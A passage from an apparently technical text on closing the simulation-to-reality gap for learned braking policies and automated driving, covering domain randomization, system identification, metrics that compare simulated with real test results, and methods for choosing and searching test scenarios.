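Suppose the braking policy trains on friction between 0.3 and 0.9, has no memory, and gets no useful information about friction from the camera. Its decision then depends only on the car's present speed and distance. To stop on every road in the range, it must always start braking at 38 m, the stopping distance at a friction of 0.3. On a dry road with a friction of 0.9, the car could have stopped in 12.7 m, so it brakes about 25 m earlier than necessary. The policy needs this extra distance to be robust, and better training of the same kind of policy can't remove it.

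Training may also fail to produce a policy this cautious, because the objective is an average. A policy that starts braking at 35 m fails only when friction is below 0.33, which is 5% of the range. If the reward for driving on is large enough, this policy can score a higher average than a more cautious one, despite colliding on one road in twenty. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues tried optimizing a lower quantile of the return, so that the worst cases count for more. Another approach is to train an adversary that chooses disturbances to make the policy fail. Muratore and colleagues warn that an adversary without limits can always create situations that no policy could handle, from which the policy learns nothing.

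A policy that remembers the last few moments does not have to treat every road as icy. It can brake fully at 38 m and observe how quickly the car slows. After 0.2 seconds, the speed has dropped by 1.8 metres per second on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but by only 0.6 on an icy road with a coefficient of 0.3. On the icy road the car keeps braking and stops just in time, while on the dry road it releases the brakes and drives on for another 20 m or more. The passengers feel a jolt, but gentler braking would not be enough, because the limit of the tyres' grip can be measured only by reaching it.

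### Why memory helps in theory

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this kind of training succeeds. The paper models the simulator as a set of decision processes, one for each parameter setting ξ, and assumes that one of them is the real world. The processes share states and actions but differ in how an action changes the state. Each episode uses one process, drawn at random, for all H steps. Ideally, domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average return over the set, and that policy can use everything that has happened so far in the episode.

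They measure a policy π by

Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real,

the difference between the return of the best possible policy in the real world and the return of π there. Unlike the performance gap, this compares two policies in the same world, so it is large for a car that crashes where another policy could have stopped it.

The main step of the proof assumes that some reference policy loses at most C in each of M simulators, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The randomization policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Because no loss can be negative, its loss in any one simulator is at most the total across all of them. If one of the simulators matches the real world, the loss there is therefore at most M × C.

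It remains to construct a good reference policy. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the reference policy first tries the actions that best reveal which one it is in, like the burst of full braking, and then behaves optimally for that simulator. The gap then grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. If some simulators are almost alike, identification may be impossible, but it also matters less. The gap is then at most of the order of

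D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D, the diameter, is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. A policy that did everything wrong could lose as much as H, so with a long enough episode the loss per step approaches zero. Without memory there is no such guarantee, because a policy that can't identify its surroundings may go on making the same mistake at every step. Chen and colleagues also show that for any policy there is a set of simulators on which it loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

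In practice, parameter ranges are continuous, so a training run will almost never draw the exact friction of the real road. The theory then requires p(ξ) to give some probability to simulators close to the real world, and the policy's return to change smoothly among them. The main term of the bound is divided by that probability. Doubling the ranges of ten parameters can make the probability 1,024 times smaller and weaken the guarantee by at least the same factor, even for a policy with perfect memory.

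These results are more useful for explaining why randomization can work than for predicting how well it will work. With 100 simulators and a diameter of 10 steps, the expression above is larger than H, and therefore useless, until an episode lasts more than two billion steps (ignoring the constant factor). The theory also assumes a finite number of actions, although brakes and motors usually accept a continuous range of commands. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds of this type need at least the finite-action assumption.

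The diameter is a more serious problem for safety. A robot arm that drops a cup can pick it up and try again, but a car that hits a pedestrian can't return to the state before the collision. Chen and colleagues prove that without a bounded diameter, the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as having no guarantee.

### Measuring the system first

A developer can also reduce the uncertainty before training through system identification, which means running experiments on the real system and choosing the simulator parameters that best reproduce the results. For the braking car, one full stop is enough to determine friction. If the car takes 16.4 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, the friction coefficient on that road is 0.7.

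Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization for a policy that swings a pendulum upright. A second simulator stood in for the real pendulum, with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both. They estimated the mass and length by applying random torques, recording the motion through a noisy sensor and choosing the values that best predicted the next velocity. They then trained policies in different ways and tested them on the second simulator, where returns are negative and higher is better.

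| Training simulator | Average return |
|---|---|
| initial guess, no randomization | −771 |
| initial guess, varied by up to 50% | −764 |
| full range from 0.3 to 3.0, which includes the true values | −749 |
| estimate from 5 test runs, no randomization | about −420 |
| estimate from 10 test runs, no randomization | −344 |
| estimate from 50 test runs, no randomization | −337 |

Ten short measurements improved the policies far more than any amount of randomization did. After 50 runs, the policies were no longer improving much, although the estimates of mass and length were still well off, so the simulator did not need to be exact. Once measurements were available, randomizing around the estimate made the results worse.

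The third row is surprising because the full range includes the true pendulum, as the theory requires, but still gives a poor policy. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because their ideal policy has memory and perfect training. These policies apparently had no memory, and Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that training may have been too short for such a wide range.

The experiment also favoured measurement because the simulator used the same equations as the "real" pendulum, and only the mass and length were unknown. Real robots have friction, loose gears and delays that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Lowrey and colleagues found in 2018 that a policy trained on one carefully identified model transferred to a real three-fingered robot, but that training on several models made the policy more robust to modelling errors. Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring what can be measured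 and randomizing over the remaining uncertainty, which fits both results.

If the simulator's equations themselves are wrong, developers can add a learned correction, called a residual model. In an example cited by Aljalbout and colleagues, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the aerodynamic forces missing from the standard model of a fast quadrotor. Such a correction needs data from the real system and is most trustworthy in the kind of flight in which those data were collected.

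### Fitting the distribution to real data

Instead of using a single estimate or a guessed range for the simulator's parameters, developers can learn their distribution, p(ξ), from the real system. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) treats this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a policy on a given distribution, and the outer one is to test that policy on the real system and adjust the distribution to improve the result. Compared with a default distribution, this raised performance by an average of 102% for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a simulated walking one, but the "real system" was again a second simulator. With a real robot, each adjustment would require another round of physical tests.

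The distribution of simulator parameters that trains the best policy does not have to describe the real system accurately. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a study in which parameters chosen for good control worked better than the most likely ones. This is fine for training, but a simulator tuned to produce good policies is not necessarily good for testing them.

Another method, DROPO, uses existing recordings, so it doesn't need to try out a half-trained policy. It sets the simulator to a recorded state, applies the recorded action under many values of ξ drawn from p(ξ), and uses the results to estimate how probable the recorded next state is. It then adjusts p(ξ) to make the recordings as probable as possible.

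Resetting the simulator to each recorded state requires an exact description of that state, which is unavailable for a soft robot because its body can bend anywhere. Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*, therefore reset the simulator only at the start and replay all the actions from there. Errors accumulate during a replay, so their method fits the opening steps first and gradually includes later ones. They evaluated it only in simulation.

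A distribution fitted to recordings reflects only the conditions recorded. If a car's recorded stops range from 15 to 18 m, the fitted friction coefficient will lie roughly between 0.64 and 0.76. A policy trained on that range will leave less unnecessary braking distance than one trained on 0.3 to 0.9, but if all the stops took place in summer, its training will not include icy roads.

### Adapting during use and adding real data

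The memory policy described above adapts without explicitly estimating friction. Other designs use a separate component to make the estimate. In rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2021 for a four-legged robot, the policy first trains with a compressed summary of the true simulator parameters. Because these parameters are unavailable outside the simulator, a second network then learns to reconstruct the summary from the robot's recent states and actions. The robot walked on various outdoor surfaces without any real training data.

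Adaptation lets one policy handle many conditions with less loss of performance than a fixed compromise, and it can follow changes that occur after conditions were last measured. But it takes time and depends on events that reveal the current conditions. A walking robot gets information about the ground at every step, but a car gets little information about friction until it brakes hard, and by then it may be too close to an obstacle to stop.

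Developers can also mix simulated and real data during training. *Point Bridge* (2026) cites several studies in which policies trained on both outperformed policies trained on real data alone, even though the simulations did not match reality closely. Real recordings contain effects that nobody thought to model, which is an advantage over methods that only adjust existing simulation parameters. But they are expensive to collect, and any used for training can no longer serve as an independent check of the result.

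### Errors outside the range

Domain randomization assumes that the real world is, or closely resembles, a member of the training set. This assumption matters most for a tester, and no one can confirm it using the simulator alone. Leibovich and colleagues call it the hypothesis underlying domain randomization and write it as P_DR(φ_real) > 0, meaning that the distribution used in training must give the real world's parameters a probability above zero.

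On wet ice with a friction of 0.15, the car needs about 76 m to stop. A policy trained on friction values from 0.3 to 0.9 starts braking 38 m from the obstacle and hits it at 38 km/h. Memory doesn't help, because the policy first brakes hard at 38 m, and by then the car could not stop in time even if the policy knew the friction exactly. Testing the policy on new random draws from the same range would not reveal the problem, because those draws also exclude friction below 0.3.

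The developer can correct this error by extending the friction range to 0.15, and then either accept a braking distance of 76 m or rely on detecting ice earlier. This correction is possible because friction is one of the simulator's parameters, but a developer has no range to extend for a mechanism the simulator omits.

Suppose the simulator omits the brakes' 0.1-second delay, which adds 1.5 m to the real stopping distance. A policy that always starts braking 38 m from the obstacle still stops in time on any road with a friction above about 0.31, because the extra distance it leaves for ice also covers the delay. On a road with a friction of 0.3, it hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h. Nobody planned for the delay, and the policy tolerates it on most roads only because starting to brake earlier happens to compensate for both slippery roads and delayed brakes.

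Developers can make a policy trained in simulation more likely to work outside it by adding random forces and noise that don't represent any specific effect. In 2018, Tan and colleagues combined random forces with randomized parameters, a restricted set of observations and careful system identification, and transferred a walking policy to a real four-legged robot. But random forces help only with simulation errors that have somewhat similar effects. Training with many friction values also won't keep a car on an icy road from hitting an obstacle that fog hides until it is 25 m away.

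## Measuring how far simulated results differ from real ones

Only real stops can show how well the simulator predicts the braking policy's behaviour, however the policy was trained. A tester runs the same version of the software through matched cases in the simulator and on a track, chooses which results to compare, and decides how large a difference is acceptable for the claim being tested. Setting this limit before seeing the results is better, because afterwards almost any difference can seem acceptable.

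### Matching the runs

*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes how Volvo Cars checked a simulator it uses to test planning and control software. The automated car had to respond to a stationary vehicle, a vehicle that cut in ahead of it, and a vehicle that changed lanes and revealed a stationary one. The team drove each scenario five times on a test track, using a soft dummy on a motorised platform as the other vehicle.

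Because real runs never start in exactly the same way, the team aligned the recordings by the distance between the two vehicles and set the simulated car's speed to the average from the track. It also adjusted the range of the simulated sensor to match the real car's performance on the track. That adjustment is reasonable in a test of planning and braking, but it means the study gives no evidence that the simulator can predict when a car will detect an obstacle.

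The tolerable difference depends on how close the case is to the pass/fail limit. An error of 1 m in the simulated stopping distance can change whether the car passes at a friction coefficient of 0.6, where it stops with only 90 cm to spare, but not at 0.7.

Real runs also differ from one another, and a simulator can't match all of them. In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues use this variation to decide how far a simulated run may differ from a real one. At Daimler Truck, they drove a truck towards a stationary car five times and calculated how much the runs differed in position, speed and heading. They set limits that should, with 95% confidence, cover 95% of such differences. A simulated run counts as equivalent to a real one if every pass-or-fail result matches and the differences stay below the limits. Their simulated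 run was equivalent to three of the five real ones.

With this method, having fewer real runs makes their spread less certain and the limits wider, so a simulator passes more easily when the real data are poor. In a second scenario, where the truck turned right across a pedestrian's path, there were only three real runs, and the limit for position was 6.7 (presumably metres) instead of 2.4. The manoeuvre was also different, so the number of runs may not explain the whole increase. The spread shows how repeatable the real runs are, and the tester still has to judge whether an error of that size is acceptable for the claim being made.

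### What to compare

A tester can compare the two sets of results at several levels, from the raw sensor signals up to the final verdict.

| Level | Example of a measure | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals | number and strength of lidar returns from a target | whether the software detects the target |
| Perception output | share of pedestrians detected | whether the car brakes in time |
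| Trajectories | distance between the two paths, difference in speed | whether a small difference changes the outcome |
| Safety outcomes | collision rate, shortest time to collision | whether the same scenarios cause the collisions |
| Verdicts | pass or fail in each scenario | whether the car passed for the same reason |

Errors can also enter below the lowest of these levels, in the conditions the sensors face. At many test sites, for example, simulated rain is real water sprayed from nozzles above a real sensor. Operators usually describe it by the rate they set, in millimetres per hour. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European facilities set to 50 mm/h. One produced an average of 31 mm/h and the other 39. Two lidars that passed a "50 mm/h" test, one at each site, would have faced different amounts of rain, and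 both tests would have been easier than the label suggests.

Matching the rain rate isn't enough, because lidar also responds to the size, speed and number of the drops. In an experiment discussed by Xia and colleagues, Montalban and colleagues found that artificial rain reduced the number of lidar returns from a target, but that the number partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm/h. They attributed the recovery to differences in nozzles, drop sizes and spray pattern between settings. Someone who looked only at the rain rates would have wrongly concluded that the lidar works better when rain becomes very heavy.

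Xia and colleagues rate each path a test could take through simulated rain. They took measurements at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m, then compared the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rain and the lidar returns with 728 samples recorded in real rain. They give each path an equivalent real rainfall, a margin of uncertainty and a realism score. The two paths they preferred were equivalent to 11.5 ± 0.3 and 8.3 ± 0.3 mm/h, so moving a test by a metre or two could change the rainfall by more than a third.

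Simulated and real tests can produce the same verdict, the highest level of comparison, even when the simulator is wrong. Reisgys and colleagues deliberately added an error to the simulated truck's measurement of its distance from the car ahead. The simulated truck braked too early, but only the comparison of trajectories revealed the error. The truck still matched all five real runs on every criterion: it avoided a collision, kept above the minimum time to collision, warned the driver, and applied first partial and then full braking.

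In one of the three track runs of the turning scenario, the truck's assistance system did not brake for the pedestrian, and the test driver braked instead. The simulated system did brake. Both runs ended without a collision, so comparing only collisions would have counted them as agreeing.

### Distributions

Stopping distances and sensor readings vary from run to run, so testers often compare two whole distributions. The area validation metric does this with cumulative distribution functions. F(x) is the share of results that are no larger than x, and the metric is the area between the simulated and the real curve:

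AVM = ∫ |F_sim(x) − F_real(x)| dx.

The result has the same unit as x. If three real stops leave 1, 3 and 5 m of clear road and three simulated stops leave 2, 4 and 6 m, the metric is 1 m. A corrected version first removes the simulator's systematic offset, or bias, which is also 1 m here, so the remaining area is zero. The simulated stops therefore have the right spread but consistently leave too much clear road.

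In *Statistical Evaluation of Radar Simulation Models Towards Real Data*, Wikman and Nilsen (2025) applied both versions to radar models at Volvo Cars, using scenarios in which a car approaches either a slower car or a cyclist hidden behind an obstruction. The simulated radar tended to report more detections than the real one. The area validation metric can't show this by itself, because each curve rises from 0 to 1 regardless of how many detections it contains. The metric would be zero even if a simulator reported every real detection twice, so they also plotted the number of detections over time.

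The metric also doesn't depend on which result belongs to which scenario. If the real car stops with 1 m to spare in scenario A and 5 m in scenario B, and the simulator predicts 5 m for A and 1 m for B, the metric is again zero. Rare but serious errors barely affect it. Suppose 99 of 100 simulated stops are exactly right. In the other one, the simulated car stops with 50 cm to spare, but the real car needs another 50 cm of road and hits something. That error raises the metric from zero to only 1 cm.

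### Correlations and rankings

The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship. For simulated values s and real values m, with means s̄ and m̄, it is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² ).

Fei and colleagues calculated the correlation r within each run, so that sᵢ and mᵢ are the simulated and measured values of one signal at the same moment. Most of their correlations exceeded 0.9. They also calculated a relative error, which is the root-mean-square difference between the two signals divided by the root-mean-square size of the measured one. In one run on a curve, the sideways acceleration had a correlation of 0.98 but a relative error of 27%. A high correlation can occur with a large error because r is unaffected by scale and offset, so it would be 1 even if a simulated car always braked half as hard as the real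 one.

Averaging can also flatter a simulator. In the scenario where a vehicle changes lanes to reveal another, the relative error in distance ranged from 8% to 44% across four track runs, but it was only 14% against the average of those runs. No real car drove the average run. (Two of the four runs had gone poorly on the track, so not all of this error belongs to the simulator.)

In robotics, researchers more often calculate r across policies, with sᵢ and mᵢ as the success rates of policy i in simulation and in reality. As with signals, r ignores a constant offset. One very bad policy can also produce a high correlation on its own. Suppose four policies succeed in 0, 90, 92 and 94% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 0, 94, 92 and 90%. The correlation is 0.997, but the simulator reverses the order of the three good policies, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between.

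The mean maximum rank violation measures such mistakes directly. For each policy i, it takes the largest difference in real success rate, |mᵢ − mⱼ|, between i and any policy j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i. If there is no such policy, the value is zero. It then averages these values over all policies. In the example the values are 0, 4, 2 and 4, so the average is 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the wrong policy here would lower the real success rate only slightly, whereas mistaking the policy that never succeeds for the best one would produce a very large violation.

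This measure also does not detect a constant offset between simulated and real success rates, and its reliability depends on how precisely researchers know the real rates. With 20 real attempts per policy, the difference between 90% and 94% is less than one success, so the policies' measured real-world order may be due to chance. Even a good ranking of four policies does not show which scenarios make any of them fail.

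### A table of verdicts

Suppose a tester runs 100 matched scenarios. The car fails 20 of them in simulation, 15 in reality, and 9 in both.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 9 + 74 = 83 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulator misses 6 of the 15 real failures (40%), and 11 of its 20 alarms are false (55%). A program that always predicted a pass would have a higher agreement rate, matching reality in 85 scenarios, without detecting any failures.

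The simulator is still informative. If its verdicts were unrelated to the real outcomes, we would expect only three failures in common and agreement in 71 scenarios. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (83 − 71) / (100 − 71) = 0.41. A simulated pass also halves the probability of a real failure, from 15% to 7.5% (6 of 80). Whether that is good enough depends on the use. Finding nine real failures among 20 simulated failures may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but someone deciding whether to release the car would have to consider the six real failures that the simulator missed.

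Overall agreement also depends on how many easy scenarios the tester includes. If 900 more scenarios pass both in simulation and in the real world, agreement rises to 98.3%, but the simulator still misses 40% of the real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report the full table and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass-or-fail limit. This seems clearly right, since readers can calculate every other figure from the table but can't reconstruct it from an agreement rate.

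Testers may also want to use stricter criteria in simulation when missing a real failure is worse than raising a false alarm. For example, they might require the simulated car to stop with at least 1 m to spare. Suppose this turns 12 simulated passes into failures, four of which are real failures. The simulator now misses only 2 of the 15 real failures (13%), but 19 of its 32 alarms are false (59%). Agreement between simulated and real results drops to 79%, even though the test is now better at its main purpose, detecting real failures.

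With only 15 real failures, the miss rate itself is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 15 runs from about 16% to 68%. Running the simulator again doesn't narrow this interval, because the shortage is of real failures, and those are the expensive part. (The same paired runs can also help to correct a simulated estimate of the failure rate.)

### Four settings for one small car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares verdicts in detail. The researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles. One of its two driving systems was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and the other used lidar to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, the real car's driving system received simulated sensor data, while in mixed reality it received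 real sensor data with virtual objects inserted.

On an easy track, neither system failed in any setting. The numbers of failures in the other scenarios were as follows:

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
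| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | no test | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | no test | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the same track, the simulator gave only false alarms about the camera system and false confidence about the lidar system. In the unfamiliar room, it gave false confidence about the camera system as well. No single correction for a pessimistic or optimistic simulator would fix all three errors.

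The trajectories in mixed reality were also closer to the real ones than those in pure simulation. The researchers compared them by Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. For the camera system at the bend, the distance from the real path was 3.25 m in pure simulation and 0.30 m in mixed reality. For the lidar system, it was 1.37 m and 0.84 m. The measure ignores timing, so a car that follows the right path but brakes late can still have a small Fréchet distance. A test of braking should therefore compare speeds too.

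The study also shows which errors mattered. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled on average 87 cm further than the real one, which covered 2.87 m. Using the real car in the vehicle-in-the-loop setting reduced this average error to 1 cm, but the camera system still failed every run at the bend, so the errors in its images were enough to make it fail. When the researchers replaced the obstacle positions detected by the lidar system with the true ones, the real car's failures fell from four in eight to none. The simulator had missed those failures because its lidar was more accurate than the real one.

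The study is limited by its use of a model car and by the small number of runs, three to eight per entry. The simulator's graphics were also not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. Two results of four failures in eight runs could match partly by luck, although the collisions occurred at the same place. Still, a difference between 5 out of 5 and 0 out of 5 is hard to explain by chance.

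### Why realistic images are not enough

Few studies compare the verdicts that simulated and real tests produce. Of the 235 papers Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% report some kind of validation or measurement. But 107 report measures of sensor data or perception, 34 report safety outcomes, and only eight report pass-or-fail or disengagement rates (how often a human takes over). Only 61 use measures from more than one of four families (sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes), and three use all four. In 14 papers, the reference was itself entirely simulated. Such a comparison can miss errors that both simulators share, such as leaving ice out of winter driving.

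Of the 179 papers that try to reduce the gap (76% of the total), 15 do not substantively evaluate whether they succeeded. Other researchers can rarely check the work, because 80% of all the papers report no public code, data or other material.

Measures of image quality are popular partly because they are easy to calculate, but an image's realism affects the test verdict only if it changes the software's behaviour enough to turn a pass into a failure. In a camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a distant pedestrian measuring 20 by 50 pixels takes up about one two-thousandth of the area. A simulator could draw the pedestrian badly and the rest of the street perfectly, and still score almost perfectly on any measure that averages over all pixels. An odd colour in the sky would lower the score much more but might not affect the vehicle's braking.

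Image realism can affect how closely simulated results match real ones. In the model-car experiments, structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, rose from 0.21 for simulated images with obstacles to 0.93 in mixed reality, and the camera system's test outcomes then matched those in the real world. The better images made no difference to the lidar system, which found obstacles without a camera. Even a perfect image does not correct a braking delay of 0.1 seconds, which is enough to cause a collision at a friction coefficient of 0.6.

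Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that trace how a discrepancy affects the software's behaviour and then the verdict. One such experiment replaced the lidar's detections with true positions. A tester can also add a known error, as Daimler Truck did, and increase it until the verdict changes. The mapping study could not establish how many of the 235 papers trace a discrepancy through to a verdict. Using several families of measures is not enough to trace one, because a paper can report an image score and a collision rate without connecting them.

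### When the software changes

A performance gap depends on the system and the conditions, so it can change when the software is updated, even if the simulator stays the same. The original braking software stops in time both in a simulator that assumes a friction of 0.8 and on a road where the friction is 0.7. On that same road, the trained policy that starts braking at 14.3 m hits the obstacle. An update that delays braking, perhaps to spare passengers unnecessary stops, can use up the safety margin in the same way.

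A design change can shrink a margin, but it can also make earlier comparisons of simulated and real results much less relevant, as the camera and lidar systems showed. If Volvo or Daimler replaced a lidar-based planner with a camera network, a good record of matching verdicts from simulated and real tests of the old system would provide very little evidence about the new one, because the new system depends on images that the old one did not use.

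A measurement of the road's friction or the brake's delay still holds after a software update, as long as the hardware stays the same. The verdicts may no longer hold, so after each change the tester has to repeat at least some of the matched runs, preferably starting with those in which the simulated car stops with little room to spare.

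## Choosing the scenarios and arguing that they suffice

Even if a simulator agrees with the track results in all 100 matched scenarios, testing may miss a failure in a scenario that nobody ran. Testers therefore have to decide which scenarios to run and argue that they have run enough.

### From the operating domain to a single run

Testers start from the operational design domain and work down through three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one". A logical scenario turns this description into parameters with ranges, such as a speed of 10 to 25 m/s, a distance of 20 to 100 m at which the obstacle first becomes visible, and a friction coefficient of 0.3 to 0.9. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can run in a simulator, picks one value from each range, such as 15 m/s, 20 m and 0.6.

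According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, testers write scenarios by hand, generate them from parameter ranges, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports. Handwritten scenarios cover only what experts think of, while driving logs record mostly uneventful driving. For *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from drone footage of German motorways, treating each of over 100,000 vehicles in turn as the one under test. They found 102,308 cases of following a car that was cruising in its lane, but only 819 of merging into an occupied lane.

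Crash reports supply rarer events, but they describe the accidents of human drivers. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Human drivers don't have that problem, so ordinary crash reports would not lead testers to check for it.

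### Searching for failures

Instead of guessing which values in a logical scenario are dangerous, testers can let a program look for them. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, did this for software that plans a car's path on a two-lane highway with another vehicle ahead. They varied the speeds of the two vehicles and the initial distance between them. Their search works as follows:

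1. Pick 15 combinations spread across the ranges and simulate each one.
2. Score each run by how dangerous it was. One score was the car's greatest sideways displacement, with 3.5 m or more counting as leaving the road.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested combination and how uncertain the prediction is.
4. Draw at random one complete set of scores that the model considers plausible, and select the combination with the highest score in it. Uncertain regions sometimes come out on top by chance, so the search explores them as well as returning to regions it knows to be dangerous.
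5. Simulate that combination, add the result to the data, and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The team had also simulated a full grid of 1,331 combinations, so it knew which failures the search could find. The car left the road in 56 of these runs, and the planner could not compute a path in 52. The search typically found an example of each kind of failure in fewer than 100 simulations.

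Comparing the search with a full grid overstates the saving, because finding a first failure doesn't require running the whole grid. Each kind of failure took up about 4% of the grid, so picking combinations at random would have found a given kind after about 25 runs on average. A guided search is more useful when failures are much rarer than this and the score rises gradually towards them.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explains that some failures will always be possible in traffic, so a developer also needs to know which ones to expect. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). At every time step, a second program chose how the pedestrians accelerated and what errors the car's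 sensors made. It lost points for each improbable choice and many more if the run ended without a collision. Reinforcement learning then trained it to cause collisions through the most probable choices.

In one layout, the car hit a pedestrian who did almost nothing unusual except keep walking, because its software ignored everyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest that the software should also take account of people beyond the kerb. In the other two layouts, the program made a pedestrian turn towards the car, which gave the developers nothing to fix. The program was working as specified, since failure was defined as any collision. Limiting the search to collisions that are the car's fault requires a formal definition of fault.

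Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable collisions and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a more varied set of collisions. The method also relies on a model of pedestrians to calculate how likely a collision is. Koren and colleagues assumed that people on average hold their course, wherever the car is and whether or not they are paying attention.

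### When the search finds nothing

Any failure a search finds is a failure in the simulator, but what we can conclude from finding none depends on how good the search was. Awasthi and colleagues also tried a greedier rule for step 4 that favours combinations likely to beat the worst score so far. With a limit of 150 simulations, it missed at least one of the two kinds of failure in five of ten searches using one score and in two of ten using another. Someone who had run only one of those searches might have concluded that the missing kind did not exist.

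With six parameters and a grid of 19,800 combinations, one search that used the original rule took 472 simulations to find cases where the planner failed to compute a path, because it was guided by the sideways displacement, which didn't indicate where those failures were. Alternating between two scores made the search more reliable. But the team knew from the grid that there were two kinds of failure, so the searches could stop once they had found an example of each, whereas a tester with new software wouldn't know how many kinds to look for.

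Random testing at least allows a simple calculation. If failures occupy 1% of the parameter space, 100 random runs miss them all with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a guided search, there is no equally simple figure, because each choice depends on the earlier results. Nor is the share of failing runs a failure rate, since the search seeks out failures. (Importance sampling can correct for this when the tester knows how the search changed the probabilities.)

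Even a perfect search covers only the logical scenario it searches. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, distinguishes coverage of the parameter space, of the dangerous scenarios in it, and of the system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. For example, a search could find every dangerous combination of speed, distance and friction without revealing that the camera fails in low sun.

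### Covering every category

The most common way to argue that the scenarios suffice is to list scenario categories and show that the tests include each one. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes PEGASUS, a German research project that developed a scenario-based method of this kind because testing by distance was impractical. The international standard ISO 34502 also organizes safety evaluation around scenarios, which it groups by whether the difficulty lies in perception, traffic or vehicle control.

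The argument holds only if the list contains every category that matters and the runs tested in each category represent the rest of that category. The second condition can fail when one category includes emergency stops at a friction of 0.8 and at 0.3, since the car in the braking example passes one and fails the other.

De Gelder and colleagues measure coverage with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle at left". If L is the set of tags, C the set of categories and N(l, c) the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, the coverage is

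(1 / (n |L| |C|)) · Σ min(n, N(l, c)),

where the sum runs over all combinations of tag and category. It reaches 100% when each combination has at least n scenarios. In the motorway data, with ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. But all 18 tags describe the types, positions and movements of vehicles, and none describes weather or light. The result would have been the same if every recording came from a dry summer afternoon.

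De Gelder and colleagues also measured how much of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario, and found that about 75% did. They point out that adding a category called "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise this to 100%, as would replacing all the categories with "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". They warn that such scenarios can leave out important information, such as another vehicle's path.

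A coverage percentage is attractive because it gives testers a reachable target. But 100% is reachable only if someone draws up a finite list of scenarios, and any scenario missing from that list does not lower the score.

### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing starts from parameters and their values. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take 113 days at one second per run. A tester may settle for covering every pair, so that each value of each parameter occurs at least once with each value of every other parameter.

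If each parameter has five values, any two parameters have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values. A test contains only one of these pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests. The number of tests stays small because each test of ten parameters covers one pair for each of the 45 ways to choose two parameters. For up to six parameters, 25 tests are enough. Ten parameters need somewhat more, but still only dozens.

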